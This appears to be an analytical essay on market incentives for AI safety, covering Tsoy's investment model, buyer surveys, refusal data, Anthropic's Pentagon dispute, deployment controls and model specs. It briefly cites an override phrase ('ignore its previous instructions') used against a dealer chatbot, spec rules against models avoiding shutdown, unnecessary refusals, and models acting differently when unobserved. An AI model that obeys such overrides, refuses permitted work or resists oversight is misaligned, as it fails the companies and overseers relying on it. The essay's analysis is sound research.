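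Besides relying on customers, Anthropic's founders made the company a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests against its stated purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. Its purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company generally elects a majority of the board. This kind of structure is useful only if profit and safety might sometimes conflict. In the two-task model, it would protect the developer's own concern for deeper properties, regardless of what buyers pay for.

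Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus treats alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering matter and that Anthropic is "downplaying their willingness to pay real costs for safety". This is weak evidence about customers, because investors might dislike safety spending beyond what customers will pay for. A company would then have reason to keep quiet about that spending, even if the rest of its safety spending were very profitable.

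### A market in which accidents cost money

The claim appears in interviews and filings with little explanation of the mechanism. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, offers one using a mathematical model of a developer that sells access to several competing companies. In the paper's example, travel agencies put a chatbot on their websites. The chatbot lowers their costs but sometimes gives bad legal advice about canceling a booking, which damages the agency's reputation or leads to a fine. Tsoy assumes that the agencies, not the developer, bear all the losses from such accidents.

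The two sides move in this order:

1. The developer decides how much safety training to give its AI model.
2. Each deploying company bargains with the developer over the fee for access.
3. Each company decides how much safety work to add, for example by training the AI model further on its own data.
4. The companies decide how much to sell, and customers' demand sets the prices.

Everyone looks ahead, so Tsoy solves the game from the last step to the first. A company knows that accidents will raise its cost per sale, and that higher costs will lose it business to its rivals. Its cost per sale is

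a + b/kᵝ

Here *k* is the total level of safety, the developer's contribution plus the company's own. The cost that would remain with a perfectly trained AI model is *a*, and *b* is what accidents cost the company per sale at the starting level of safety, *k* = 1. β (beta) measures how quickly accidents become rarer as safety work accumulates. Tsoy takes this form from research showing that errors tend to fall in a regular way as training data grow.

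Two more quantities determine the company's choice. *A* is how strongly its profit responds to its cost per sale, and λ (lambda) is the price of a unit of safety work. The company wants the sum of its accident losses and its safety spending, Ab/kᵝ + λk, to be as small as possible. At the best level, one more unit of safety work saves exactly what it costs, so βAb/kᵝ⁺¹ = λ, which gives

k = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

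For example, if β = 1, *A* = 100, λ = 0.01 and *b* = 0.04, the formula gives the square root of 400, so the company chooses a safety level of 20. If accidents become four times as expensive, *b* rises to 0.16 and the formula gives the square root of 1,600, so the level doubles to 40. The table compares these choices with other levels.

| Safety level *k* | Cost of safety work | Accident losses plus safety work, *b* = 0.04 | Accident losses plus safety work, *b* = 0.16 |
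|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.70 |
| 20 | 0.20 | **0.40** | 1.00 |
| 40 | 0.40 | 0.50 | **0.80** |
| 80 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 1.00 |

In this example, fear of embarrassment improves safety, as supporters of the view expect. Accidents become half as frequent because each one costs the company four times as much. The company adds safety to lose less money and doesn't need to care about safety for its own sake.

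The formula gives the total as long as the developer contributes less than *k*. With *b* = 0.04, a company adds 15 if its developer contributes 5, and 8 if its developer contributes 12. Once the developer's contribution passes 20, the company adds nothing and the developer alone determines how safe the product is.

### Who does the safety work

Tsoy's model expresses Amodei's "synergy" mathematically. The developer in the model loses nothing when a chatbot embarrasses a travel agency, but it still has a reason to prevent this because a safer AI model is worth more to the agencies, and bargaining gives the developer a share of that gain through higher fees.

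But the developer pays the full cost of its safety training and receives only part of the benefit, so it may do less than would be best even for the industry. If it receives half of each company's gain under a flat subscription fee, and quadrupling its training only doubles its contribution to the companies' own tasks, it does roughly a quarter of the training that would maximize the industry's total profit, as long as the companies still add work of their own. The companies would be willing to pay jointly for more training, but each bargains alone.

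The developer's underinvestment doesn't make products less safe when each company adds enough safety work of its own to reach the same level, *k*. It is wasteful, though, because many companies separately do work that the developer could have done once for all of them. Underinvestment makes products less safe only where the developer does all the safety work. In that case, competition between the companies encourages the developer to invest more, because it makes safety more valuable to each company and raises what the developer can charge for it. Tsoy therefore concludes only that the developer may underinvest.

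The developer also invests less when it charges by the amount of text, as is usual for API access, than when it charges a flat subscription. Charging by the amount of text raises the buyer's cost of each sale, which leaves the two sides a smaller gain to divide.

Competition leads deploying companies to invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's profit. A company with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes sales from its rivals, and it doesn't count their losses when it decides how much to spend. Under Tsoy's formulas with β = 1, five companies selling very similar products (0.8 on a scale where 1 means identical) would each choose a safety level about 1.9 times the one that maximizes the industry's profit.

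The number of competitors also affects safety. When there are more companies, each sells less, so it has less to lose from accidents and spends less on preventing them. If their products are moderately similar (0.5 on the same scale), going from two companies to ten lowers each one's safety level by about a third. But when there are enough companies, the developer takes over the safety work, because one round of its training serves all of them and it collects fees from each. Total safety can then rise again with each new company.

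Tsoy proves these results within the model and doesn't estimate *b* or any other parameter from real companies' data. The calculations also assume that AI lowers companies' costs only modestly and that no company can use it to drive its rivals out of the market. These assumptions may fit travel agencies with chatbots better than software companies that now have AI write much of their code.

### Rules, fines and subsidies

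Companies choose how much safety they want based on their own losses, so a government can change the outcome by changing those losses or by setting a minimum safety level. A minimum for finished products has no effect if it is below the level companies would choose anyway. A higher minimum raises safety, and the developer does at least as much safety work as before. Tsoy contrasts this with an earlier model by Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, in which there is a single deploying company and weak safety regulation can backfire. This doesn't happen in Tsoy's model, but a very strict minimum may make companies give up using AI.

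A rule that sets a minimum safety contribution for the developer may not make the product safer. In the earlier example, if the rule raises the developer's contribution from 5 to 12, each company cuts its own from 15 to 8, and the product is as safe as before. The rule can still save the industry money, because the developer does the work once instead of each company repeating it. It makes the product safer only if it raises the developer's contribution above 20.

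Fines for accidents raise *b*, which increases safety but reduces profits. Subsidies for safety work have a similar effect. If the government paid half the cost of the companies' work, λ would fall to 0.005 and the chosen level would rise from 20 to about 28. The subsidy has to go to whoever does the additional work, which means the companies in this example and the developer in a market where it has taken over that work.

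If a law moves part of the existing liability from the companies to the developer, the developer raises its fees to cover it, and safety doesn't change. Liability that adds to the total cost of accidents usually increases safety. But it can reduce safety if much of that cost comes from accidents that no training would prevent, because the new liability then mainly makes the business less profitable and so less worth investing in.

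All these results assume perfect enforcement, including an auditor who can tell how safe a product is. That may be realistic for toxic language or bad legal advice, but an auditor would find it much harder to assess traits that a sample of outputs doesn't reveal.

### The failures that count

Tsoy's model leaves out catastrophic risk. It covers smaller errors such as toxic language, unqualified advice and help with misconduct, which become steadily rarer with more training data. It therefore gives no reason to expect corporate demand to prevent the disasters that worry Christiano, and Tsoy lists this among its limitations.

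Even for smaller errors, *b* counts only what the company itself pays. The agent described earlier was likely to do $100,000 of damage to a supplier while costing its owner $5,000. If a court made the owner pay for both losses, *b* would be 21 times as large, and with β = 1 the owner would choose about 4.6 times as much safety. Tsoy's main measure of welfare also omits the harm that accidents do to customers, so a finding that companies invest more than the market needs doesn't mean they invest enough.

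An appendix adds this harm to the calculation, which usually raises the best level of safety. But the best level can fall if much of the harm comes from accidents that training can't prevent, because safer AI lowers companies' costs, so they sell more, and the extra sales cause extra harm.

The most useful extension of Tsoy's model for judging the dispute over what buyers reward includes several kinds of safety, each with its own *b*, and companies decide on each separately. Swearing in front of customers might have a large *b* and a poorly grounded answer about refunds a moderate one. If a fault never costs the company anything, perhaps because nobody discovers it, its *b* is zero and the formula gives no investment in preventing it. With those values, the model predicts the same neglect of deeper alignment as the theory of credence goods. It also assumes that work on one kind of safety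 never makes another kind more expensive, so it can't show whether caution crowds out honesty.

The dispute is therefore partly about how large *b* is for the deeper properties, and its size may be changing. Interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst named Rolfes advised investors to treat misbehaving AI as an operational risk that grows as agents get more autonomy and access to real systems. The consequences Rolfes listed include legal liability, higher security spending, slower deployments and lost trust among business customers. When an agent with access to a company's accounts exceeds its instructions, the company may have to pay for the damage and explain it to auditors. If Rolfes is right, some failures of deeper alignment are becoming accidents that Tsoy's companies would pay to prevent, at least where they can trace the damage to the agent.

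### Competition between flawed models

Tsoy's main model has only one developer. In Tsoy's analysis, adding others lets companies threaten to switch, which lowers the fees but doesn't change investment in safety. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, reach a more hopeful result about rival developers, none of which shares the user's aims. Their example is a doctor who consults medical AI models from several drug companies. Each model favors good treatment but also favors prescribing its own maker's drugs. If all the relevant companies take part, these biases cancel out, and the average of the models' aims exactly matches the doctor's. More generally, the theorems require some weighted average of the developers' aims to come close to the user's aims in every situation. In the version nearest to corporate purchasing, the user tests each model and then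 deals only with the best. When the condition holds, a user who is getting poor results could do better in a way that also benefits at least one developer, so that developer gains by offering a more helpful model and winning the user. Competition therefore leaves the user about as well off as with a perfectly aligned model.

The condition is weaker than requiring one aligned model, and experiments by Collina and colleagues suggest that it can hold. They wrote a prompt to represent a person's values and had a language model use it to judge 1,000 ethical scenarios. They then repeated this with up to 100 rephrasings of the prompt, which represented imperfect AI models. The best weighted mixture of the rephrased versions matched the original judgments substantially better than any single version did. On opinion surveys, mixtures of real models' answers also came closer to individual people's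 answers than any one model's did.

The condition fails if all the developers lean the same way. If every developer does better when customers believe that unfinished work is finished, no average of their aims will favor telling customers the truth. Commercial developers train on similar data with similar methods and want the same customers, so they probably share some faults. The theorem about choosing the best model also assumes that the buyer can work out how much good each model would do, but a trial can't show the buyer how honest a model is when nobody is watching.

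## The view that buyers want capability, low prices and fewer refusals

Most of the companies in Fortune's account of Claude's success chose it because it did their work better. A skeptic can argue from such cases that fear of embarrassment hardly affects which models companies buy. On this view, buyers want a capable model at a low price and see refusals as defects. If that is right, demand for brand safety is too weak either to damage deeper alignment or to pay for it.

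### What companies say they want

Many surveys of AI buyers come from firms that invest in AI or sell it. Morning Consult has less at stake because it sells opinion research. Its report *The State of Enterprise AI* (2026) surveyed 3,003 American managers in July 2026, including 500 at companies with at least 5,000 employees. Among those 500, 78% called accuracy and quality "very important" in deciding whether to keep or change AI platforms, 75% said the same of security, privacy and data handling, and 73% of legal, risk and compliance requirements. Total cost ranked eighth of twelve factors, at 52%, and it ranked last among managers at companies with 1,000 to 4,999 employees.

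These answers support the claim about capability and count against the claim about price. It is less clear what they show about embarrassment. The bots at Air Canada and Cursor embarrassed those companies by giving wrong answers, so a manager who fears a similar mistake might well choose "accuracy". Compliance also covers some of what a model might say to a customer, while security is mostly about who can see the company's data. The survey also asked about platforms such as Microsoft Copilot and ChatGPT Enterprise, which employees often use for internal work. A manager choosing one of those has less reason to worry that customers will post embarrassing outputs.

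Managers whose companies had changed their AI setup in the past year also gave their reasons. At the largest companies, 49% named better quality as a major reason, 48% named security or data governance, and 22% named lower cost. Because these are reasons for actual changes, they are closer to behavior than a list of priorities is. But they are still self-reported, and managers may find it awkward to admit that they wanted a cheaper option.

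In a Harris Poll survey of 600 chief information officers, by contrast, 55% had switched model providers at least once, mainly to cut costs. Harris ran the survey for Dataiku, which sells software for managing AI models and benefits if companies expect to switch often. The two surveys' results may also differ because replacing the model behind a company's own software is a different decision from replacing the assistant its employees use.

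In investors' surveys, buyers put more weight on ability. Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026), in *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, report answers from 100 executives at very large companies. Their firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in OpenAI, and the sample wasn't random. Three quarters of the Anthropic customers surveyed were using its newest models, far more than were using its older and cheaper ones. When a closed model (one available only through its developer or a licensed cloud service) cost more than a downloadable one, executives thought its greater ability justified the higher price. But many OpenAI customers still used older models that "work well enough".

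In an older survey, from 2024, the Anthropic investor Menlo Ventures asked companies why they had moved to a new model. Security and safety came first at 46%, followed by price at 44%, performance at 42% and expanded capabilities at 41% (quoted in Willison, 2024). The four figures are close, and "security and safety" combines data protection with whatever the respondents understood by "safety". None of these surveys measures the fear of an embarrassing output separately, so they can't show that it is weak.

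### What companies buy

Purchases are better evidence of what buyers want than the reasons they state. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied API use through Microsoft's cloud and through OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many developers' models, in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*. Open-source models, which anyone can download, cost about 90% less than closed models of the same measured ability. Yet their share of the text processed stayed below 30%, according to a passage from the study quoted by whoisnnamdi in *Tokens Aren't Fungible*. If buyers had cared only about ability and price, nearly all of them would have chosen open models.

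Buyers were therefore paying a great deal for something that tests of ability don't measure, which could be cautious content, data security, technical support, speed or habit. This counts against the simplest form of the skeptical view, in which only capability and price matter, but it isn't evidence that buyers were paying for brand safety.

Estimates of how strongly buyers respond to price differ widely. Demirer and colleagues preliminarily estimate a short-run elasticity just above one, meaning a 10% price cut would raise use by slightly more than 10%. *State of AI* (2026), a study made with OpenRouter, finds that a 10% lower price is associated with only 0.5–0.7% more use. This smaller figure comes from comparing many models with different prices. Expensive models are often better, which attracts buyers despite the price, so the comparison probably understates how much a price cut would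 increase a model's use.

OpenRouter's customers are also unusual because they are mainly software developers who want to switch models easily. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) describes them as the part of the market most sensitive to price and capability. The OpenRouter data doesn't include large companies with negotiated contracts, such as a well-known bank that might pay much more for caution than these developers do.

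### Chinese models in American products

Large, well-known companies do appear in a congressional investigation published on November 20, 2026. The Republican chairmen of two House committees examined why American companies use Chinese open-weight models, which companies can download, modify and run on their own computers. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) lists cost, customization and performance close to that of the best models as the reasons for adoption. The chairmen want Congress to support American alternatives, so they have a reason to stress how far Chinese models have spread, but the companies supplied many of the details.

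Airbnb told investigators that it runs customized versions of Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant for guests and hosts that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Another summarizes about 250,000 customer support cases and calls a day. The delivery company DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. It estimated that replacing one of them, which was built into a larger system, could take six months. The third company was Anysphere, which makes Cursor and had already been embarrassed by the "Sam" incident. The three companies' uses included customer assistance, coding and taking inventory, according to Smalley's *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026).

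Airbnb's use of Qwen is the most telling case because its assistant talks to customers under Airbnb's name. It suggests that brand safety does not require a cautious model from a developer known for safety. Airbnb may fear embarrassment as much as other companies do but prefer to manage the risk itself. Companies that can retrain a model can also train it to follow their own standards of conduct, so customization may appeal to them partly because it gives them control over what the model says.

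Airbnb and DoorDash have also paid the Chinese developers nothing, and in Tsoy's model buyers' fear of embarrassment influences a developer only through fees. Any money Airbnb spends on making Qwen polite gives Alibaba no direct reason to make the next Qwen more cautious or more honest.

### The cost of a refusal

Skeptics also hold that many people dislike caution. The best data on this come from votes on Chatbot Arena. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analyzed 49,938 votes, each comparing two answers to a single request. He labeled 3,500 answers by hand and used them to train a classifier that sorted all the answers into five types. The classifier was right on 88% of the labeled answers it hadn't seen in training.

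In an ethical refusal, the model declines a request as harmful, illegal or inappropriate. In a technical refusal, the stated reason is that the model lacks the ability or information. A disclaimer is a similar warning in a response that still attempts the task.

| Type of answer | Share of answers | Won | Lost | Tied | Won against an ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.2% | 36% | 33% | 31% | – |
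| Ethical disclaimer | 1.2% | 38% | 34% | 28% | 27% |
| Technical disclaimer | 5.7% | 30% | 39% | 31% | 25% |
| Technical refusal | 3.2% | 16% | 46% | 39% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 2.7% | 8% | 51% | 41% | 4% |

Ethical refusals did worst. After Pasch controlled for which models were competing and for the length and relevance of their answers, an ethical refusal still lowered the chance of winning by about 37 percentage points. Since such refusals made up 2.7% of answers, they would lower a typical model's overall win rate by about one point. A model that refused a tenth of requests this way would lose nearly four points, which gives a developer that wants a high rank on the site a good reason to make its model refuse less.

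The results for disclaimers suggest that users mind caution less than getting no answer. A model that warned about gambling and then gave the betting formula did far better than one that declined. Users were also somewhat more forgiving when the request was plainly bad. Ethical refusals won 11% of the time when OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged the request, and 7% when it hadn't. But 70% of the ethical refusals were responses to requests that the tool had not flagged, such as jokes or questions about cheating in video games. Many of these may have been over-refusals, which a developer could remove without making the model more willing to help with serious harm.

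Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, studied competition using data from the same site, by then called LMArena. They estimated a discrete choice model, a statistical method for inferring from people's choices how much they value each feature of the options. In their model, users decide whether to make a risky request and then which answer they prefer. Proprietary models gave better answers and had larger market shares than open-source ones, but they refused more often, which left the risky requests to weaker open-source models.

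Suppose that 10 of every 100 requests are risky and that users prefer the proprietary model's answer to 80% of the others. If the proprietary model refuses the risky requests and the open model answers them, the proprietary model wins 72 requests and the open model wins 28. If a law makes both refuse the risky requests, the proprietary model wins 72 of the remaining 90, or 80%. It also wins 80% if both answer everything and users have the same preferences for risky requests. This is why Kireyev and Vitorino warn that a uniform moderation policy could concentrate the market in favor of proprietary developers. In their data, though, the stricter models still had the larger shares, so their better answers more than made up for the requests they lost by refusing.

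Arena users differ from corporate buyers because they choose to visit a site for comparing models, pay nothing, and won't be blamed for what the winning model wrote. A parcel company might welcome a refusal to write a rude poem about it, even if the refusal annoys the person who asked. Arena votes are a better guide to the preferences of employees, who want their own work done and will complain if a model declines. The votes may also help a deploying company estimate how many customers it will irritate by being too careful, but they don't measure the harm from a public embarrassment, which the company has to weigh against that irritation.

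Developers advertise reductions in needless refusals. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said that its earlier models had often refused unnecessarily and that the new ones were less likely to. In February 2025 it advertised 45% fewer unnecessary refusals for Claude 3.7 Sonnet than for the previous model. OpenAI released GPT-5 that August with a training method called safe completions, which teaches the model to give the most helpful answer that is still safe, rather than choose between helping fully and refusing. A model that gets better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones can refuse fewer harmless requests without accepting more harmful ones, so even a company afraid of embarrassment would want fewer unnecessary refusals.

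In the two-task model of a developer's effort, weaker demand for caution can raise or lower effort on deeper properties, depending on whether the two kinds of work compete or help each other. Suppose buyers pay 0.5 for each unit of caution instead of 1, while the developer's own concern for deeper properties stays at 1. If the two kinds of work compete (κ = 0.5), effort on deeper properties rises from 0.67 to 1. If they help each other (κ = −0.5), it falls from 2 to 1.67. So even if skeptics are right about buyers, that doesn't show whether buyers' indifference to caution is good or bad for alignment.

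### The Pentagon's demand

The US Department of War pushed against restrictions much harder than any Arena user could. The facts of its dispute with Anthropic come mainly from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The department had used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, since March 2025. Claude Gov's usage policy was looser than the commercial one and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations, but it prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

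In the fall of 2025, during talks about putting Claude on a new department platform, officials asked Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance of Americans. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. The company also thought that Claude, if used for surveillance, might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, and that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible.

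Secretary of War Pete Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said the department had many other vendors, none of which had raised such concerns. He said he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk if it did not accept all lawful uses by 5:00 p.m. on February 27. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. That week Elon Musk's company xAI reportedly agreed to let the military use its model Grok in classified settings without restrictions, according to Just Security's *Big Tech's Moment of Truth on AI Safety*. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon as Anthropic's talks collapsed.

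Anthropic refused. On February 27, the day President Trump announced his ban on federal use, Hegseth also forbade military contractors to do any business with the company. The formal designation followed in early March, under two laws that let the government exclude suppliers who might expose its systems to threats such as sabotage. Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts, which have disagreed:

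- In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled on August 27 that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She struck down one designation, the president's ban and the order to contractors, though she noted that the department could choose any AI vendor it liked. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was likely to appeal.
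- In Washington, a federal appeals court upheld the other designation on September 25 by two votes to one. As Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports, the majority took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing likely, because the court has reversed rulings in the executive's favor in three major cases since 2018.

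This supports the skeptical view with strong evidence that a large customer can regard a developer's restrictions as a risk in themselves, and that rivals will offer to work without them. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, so other developers can see the financial consequences of its refusal.

This case is much weaker evidence about ordinary companies. No retailer can order a developer's other customers to leave, and the department was not worried about embarrassing chatbot outputs. The restrictions were also contract terms. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see how the department used Claude, so removing them would not have changed any outputs. The same court order describes a smaller episode that is closer to what companies experience. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, was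 using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency and its partners to reduce refusals so that the model was usable for the agency's legitimate work.

### Requirements that rankings miss

Those who think buyers reward safety can reply that these data would not show it. If safety is a minimum requirement, as in the earlier hospital example, the models that meet it hardly differ in safety, and companies choose among them on ability and price. Neither surveys nor purchases will then reveal that buyers required safety.

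The Department of War publicly demanded fewer restrictions, but it also set minimum standards, which attracted no attention while Claude met them. Before the dispute, it had given Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Whenever Anthropic supplied a new model, the department and its cloud providers tested the model's security and checked its responses to realistic prompts against established baselines before approving it.

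The reply is hard to refute with ordinary sales figures, so its supporters need to say what would count as evidence. Suppose a model's rate of embarrassing answers rises from one per million to ten per million and then to a hundred per million, while its price and ability stay the same. If buyers have only a weak preference for caution, the model should lose a few customers at each step. If most buyers have a minimum requirement somewhere between ten and a hundred per million, it should lose almost no customers at the first step and a large share of them at the second.

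Researchers could look for such a drop in sales after a public failure. They could also ask companies for records of which models they rejected and why, or have managers choose between hypothetical models, including some bad enough to fail any reasonable requirement. The surveys of purchase criteria do none of this. They mostly cover products that companies kept or changed, so they mostly miss models that failed an early test.

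Airbnb's choice shows that at least one well-known company's minimum requirement is loose enough for a free model from a Chinese developer to meet after customization. The House Homeland Security Committee also warns that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations don't detect. If so, even a strict requirement could let harmful differences through.

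## Whether the pressure changes the model or stops at filters and settings

Airbnb can customize the Chinese model that answers its guests, but most companies buy access to a model they can't retrain. If system prompts and filters make the outputs cautious enough for these companies, their fear of embarrassment need not change the model at all. There is then much less reason to worry that caution crowds out deeper alignment, since a filter that catches swearing doesn't affect the model's training.

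### Five layers of control

A reply passes through several controls before a customer reads it, and different companies hold them.

| Layer | Who controls it | What it does about an embarrassing reply |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The model developer | Makes the model less likely to write it |
| Usage rules | The model developer, by contract | Forbid certain uses, but change no output |
| Default filters | The developer or cloud service, often with settings for the buyer | Block it if it falls into a category such as violence |
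| System prompt | The deploying company | Tells the model which topics and tone to keep to |
| Added guardrails | The deploying company or its vendor | Check it against the company's own rules and facts |

Fear of embarrassment does affect how models are trained, though the fear may be the developer's own rather than its customers'. OpenAI trains its models to follow the Model Spec, its public description of how they should behave. One of the three goals in the October 2025 edition is to protect the company from "legal and reputational harm" (OpenAI, 2025). In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic similarly asks the model to weigh legal, financial and reputational harm to the company.

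Usage rules, such as the surveillance ban that Anthropic kept in its dispute with the Pentagon, let a developer cut off a customer who breaks them but don't change what the model writes.

In late 2025, the default filters on Microsoft's cloud blocked hateful, sexual, violent and self-harm content rated medium severity or above. Customers could choose a stricter or looser threshold, but needed Microsoft's approval to turn the filters off. Google offered similar adjustable filters for Gemini and left them off by default for its newer models. Customers could not turn off some of Google's other protections, such as those against material that endangers children.

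Companies that deploy AI models write most system prompts themselves. Cohere, a Canadian developer that sells mainly to businesses, has offered ready-made safety modes as an alternative since 2024. The "strict" mode avoids violence, sex and profanity and is meant for uses such as customer service. The default "contextual" mode allows more, for purposes such as fiction and education. These modes involve both a setting and a change to the model, because Cohere trains its models to respond to the mode the buyer chooses.

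Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails are an example of the last layer. A company can use them to list forbidden topics and words, mask personal data, and check whether a reply agrees with documents the company supplies. Such a check might have caught Air Canada's false answer about bereavement fares. The guardrails also work with models from different developers, so a company can change models and keep its standards.

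### What the developers let a company change

The rules that AI companies write for their models show how much they expect corporate customers to decide. OpenAI ranks instructions by authority. "Root" rules rank highest, and nobody outside OpenAI can override them. "System" rules are second, and OpenAI can vary them between products. The instructions of the deploying company, which OpenAI calls the "developer", are third, followed by the user's instructions and then by guidelines that even hints from context can override. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the result as a relatively small set of fixed rules and a larger set of defaults.

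OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compared the two editions and found the order of authority essentially unchanged. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes OpenAI as setting boundaries within which deploying companies direct their applications. Most of the rules remain defaults that companies and users can change, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026).

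A deploying company can restrict the model a great deal. In examples from the 2025 edition, a recipe app's assistant declines to discuss sports news, and a shop's assistant won't sell a competitor's product. The company can also loosen some defaults, for example by asking the model to argue for one side of a question it would otherwise approach objectively. But it can't unlock everything. Even when a library's system prompt allows the model to output any book in full, the model is supposed to refuse a request for a whole copyrighted story, and no system prompt can permit sexual content involving minors.

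In another of OpenAI's examples, a user tells a car dealer's bot to ignore its previous instructions and sell a car for one dollar, and the correct response is to decline. The California Chevrolet dealer's chatbot embarrassed its owner in almost exactly this way in 2023. OpenAI doesn't mention that incident, but the example shows that the rules for training cover a problem deploying companies face. It teaches the model to obey the company over the user, which is different from general caution. A model that learned this perfectly would still write something crude if the company asked for it and no higher rule forbade it.

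Under the 2026 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec, preferences that a model infers from a user's past conversations also can't override explicit instructions of equal or higher rank, as the German trade site KIberblick explains in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). For example, a shop's AI assistant that remembers a customer likes rude jokes should still follow the shop's instruction to be polite.

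OpenAI justifies leaving companies so much room on economic grounds, trusting that those who restrict their users too much will be "less competitive in an open market". Like skeptics about brand safety, it assumes that customers punish excessive caution. OpenAI holds its own products to more commitments than those its customers build. For instance, it commits to giving ChatGPT users easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information, but only encourages deploying companies to do the same.

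Anthropic's constitution calls companies that deploy Claude "operators" and asks Claude to treat them roughly as an employee treats a fairly trusted manager. Claude should follow an unexplained restriction if a legitimate business could plausibly have a reason for it, but give less benefit of the doubt to instructions that could do more harm. An operator can give Claude another name, confine it to certain tasks, or permit content it would otherwise avoid, but can't direct Claude to work against the people using it. Claude should still tell users what it can't help with so they can look elsewhere, and point them to emergency services if a life is at risk. It should not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. A few prohibitions, such as the one on helping to make weapons capable of mass casualties, apply no matter who gives the instruction.

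Several of the rules that companies can't change concern deeper alignment. Under the 2025 Spec, a model may not pursue aims of its own, such as avoiding shutdown, and must stay within the scope of action agreed with the user. The 2026 edition adds a section on accepting human oversight and correction. But controlling the side effects of actions, which was a root rule in 2025, is now a user-level default that an explicit instruction can override. Mowshowitz was sorry to see OpenAI make this change, although according to an AI model he consulted, it made no practical difference given what users could already do.

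These rules describe what OpenAI wants, but its models don't fully follow them, so a buyer may not get the intended behavior even when no buyer can switch the rule off. When OpenAI tested its models on text-only prompts covering the Spec, its later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s for compliance.

### How far a company can move a trained model

In *Behavioural feasible set*, Taejin Park (2026) of the Bank for International Settlements argues that a company deploying a model can work within the limits that training sets but can't widen them. Park distinguishes what the developer fixes in training from what the company does with prompts and workflows and what users do with their questions. If Park is right, the developer's choices in training matter to the company because prompting can't produce every behavior it might want.

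Park wrote 20 business dilemmas with two options each. In one, tests at a food company show contamination below the legal limit but rising, and the model must recommend either to keep producing and monitor the problem or to halt production and find the source. Park counted the second option as the one that alignment training favors. Park wrote a neutral version of each dilemma and three that added pressure toward the first option, through a duty to shareholders, a financial crisis or strong competition. Each model answered every version 50 times.

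The harder a model leans toward an option, the further it has to move before it changes its recommendation. Park measures the distance by KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. If the model picks the cautious option with probability *p* when there is no pressure, the distance to an even split is

½ ln[1/(4p(1 − p))]

This is 0.51 for *p* = 0.9, 1.61 for *p* = 0.99 and 2.76 for *p* = 0.999. If training lets the model move by at most 1, no prompt can reverse the preference at *p* = 0.99 or *p* = 0.999.

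The table counts a dilemma as a reversal if the model favored the cautious option at first but chose the less cautious one more than half the time under pressure.

| Model | Dilemmas where it favored the cautious option without pressure | Reversals under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before instruction and alignment training | 10 of 20 | 20 of 30 (67%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after that training | 19 of 20 | 5 of 57 (9%) |
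| GPT-5 mini | 20 of 20 | 15 of 60 (25%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 of 20 | 1 of 60 (2%) |

The comparison between the two Llama versions is the most informative because they differ only in the later training, which made the model both more cautious and less likely to change its recommendation. The commercial models never changed their recommendation on physical safety or honesty. When the dilemma concerned the welfare of third parties, GPT reversed in 78% of cases and Claude in 11%, so a company's choice between them also affects how consistently the advice it receives will protect outsiders.

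The experiment doesn't test strong enough prompts to prove Park's conclusion that better prompting can't solve this problem. The crisis prompt described a company likely to go bankrupt within months and asked what it should do. It didn't instruct the model to put survival first, as a real system prompt could. The results show that defaults persist when a prompt describes a crisis, but not how well they would hold up against a direct instruction. They also concern ethical judgment in business advice, so they don't directly show how firmly training fixes a model's tone or its willingness to discuss crime.

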